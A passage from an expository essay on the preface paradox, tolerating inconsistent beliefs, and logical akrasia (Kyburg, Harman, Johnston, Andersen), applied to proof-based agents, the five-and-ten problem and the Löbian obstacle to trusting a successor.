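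Henry Kyburg answered by rejecting the rule that someone who believes several statements should also believe their conjunction. This is reasonable because, if each claim is 99% likely, the chance that all of them are true is just above 50% for 68 claims and just below 50% for 69. A program could therefore rely on a few of its beliefs at a time and avoid chaining hundreds of them. It would need all 301 statements to derive a contradiction from the book.

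Gilbert Harman attacked the assumption behind the paradox in his book *Change in View* (1986). He argued that what follows logically from a set of beliefs is a separate matter from what anyone should infer. If someone believes A and "if A then B" but finds B absurd, the right response may be to stop believing A. People also should not fill their minds with trivial consequences of what they already believe. A person who discovers an inconsistency but has no time to resolve it may do best to leave it alone and avoid arguments that exploit it.

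Johnston's *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning* (2022) defends some inconsistent beliefs along similar lines, but not all. In an example from Donald Davidson, Carlos has good evidence that he will fail his driving test and believes that he will, but because the thought is painful, he also believes that he won't, which is plainly irrational. In a harder example from Berislav Marušić, someone resolves for the fourth time to give up smoking. Their record suggests that they will smoke again, but the decision is theirs, which gives them a different kind of reason to believe that they won't. Someone who considered only the record might stop feeling responsible for the outcome, while someone who ignored it would be overconfident. Johnston also thinks many conflicts aren't worth resolving, such as confused beliefs about welding in someone who will never weld.

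Johnston sets out the standard two-part case for consistency. Inconsistent beliefs cannot all be true, so anyone who holds them must be wrong about something. They are also of little use to a classical reasoner, because in classical logic a contradiction entails every statement (explosion).

The argument from truth does not settle much, since Makinson's author was very probably wrong about something even without the preface. The argument from explosion depends on how the reasoner draws conclusions. People rarely derive arbitrary conclusions from a contradiction, so Harman's advice to leave it alone is realistic for them. The pump program with the classical rules couldn't follow that advice, so consistency is close to a requirement for programs of that kind. A designer who wants such a program to tolerate the author's kind of inconsistency has to give it probabilities, a limit on how many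 beliefs it combines, or a logic without explosion.

### Relying on more than the theory proves

Even an agent with consistent beliefs may depend on something its theory does not supply. Philosophers use the term *epistemic akrasia*, after the Greek word for weakness of will, for holding a belief that you consider irrational. In one example, a detective concludes late at night that Lucy is the thief. His partner reminds him that when he is this tired, he is nearly always wrong about what the evidence supports. He accepts this but still believes that Lucy did it.

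*Logical Akrasia* (Andersen 2024) extends the idea to logic. A person is *logically akratic* if they commit to a logical principle that their own theory does not endorse. Intuitionist logicians, for instance, reject the general rule that every statement is either true or false, but some use it to prove theorems about their own logic. Andersen calls the akrasia strong if the person's theory rejects the principle as invalid, and weak if the theory merely fails to endorse it.

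Andersen argues that anyone who uses PA relies on its consistency, because an inconsistent theory would be no help in telling truths from falsehoods. But PA does not prove its own consistency, so its users are at least weakly akratic. They can add the consistency of PA as an axiom, but then they rely on the consistency of the larger theory, and the problem repeats at every level. Andersen concludes that we must either suspend judgement about whether PA is consistent, which would be very odd, or accept a permanent mismatch between what we rely on and what our theory proves.

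Suspending judgement seems less odd for a program. The agent in the five-and-ten problem looks for proofs and returns an action, and its code doesn't depend on a belief that PA is consistent. The designer relies on that belief when predicting what the agent will do. The agent needs something like it only when it has to approve a successor that uses the same theory. The Löbian obstacle is then a practical form of Andersen's problem, because the agent acts on every theorem it proves but can't justify letting another agent do the same.

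Andersen suggests two ways to avoid the problem. One is to deny that "PA is consistent" is the kind of logical principle one's theory ought to prove. The other, which seems stronger, is to drop the demand that people believe such principles only if their theory proves them. Gödel showed that no one can meet that demand, and Andersen asks why the ideal shouldn't instead be agreement between what people rely on and what their practice as a whole can justify.

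Mathematicians have good grounds for trusting PA, because they have used it for more than a century and nobody has found a contradiction. A designer who gives an agent PA together with a few hundred new axioms about tanks and valves can rely on that record for the arithmetic, but the new axioms have no record yet.
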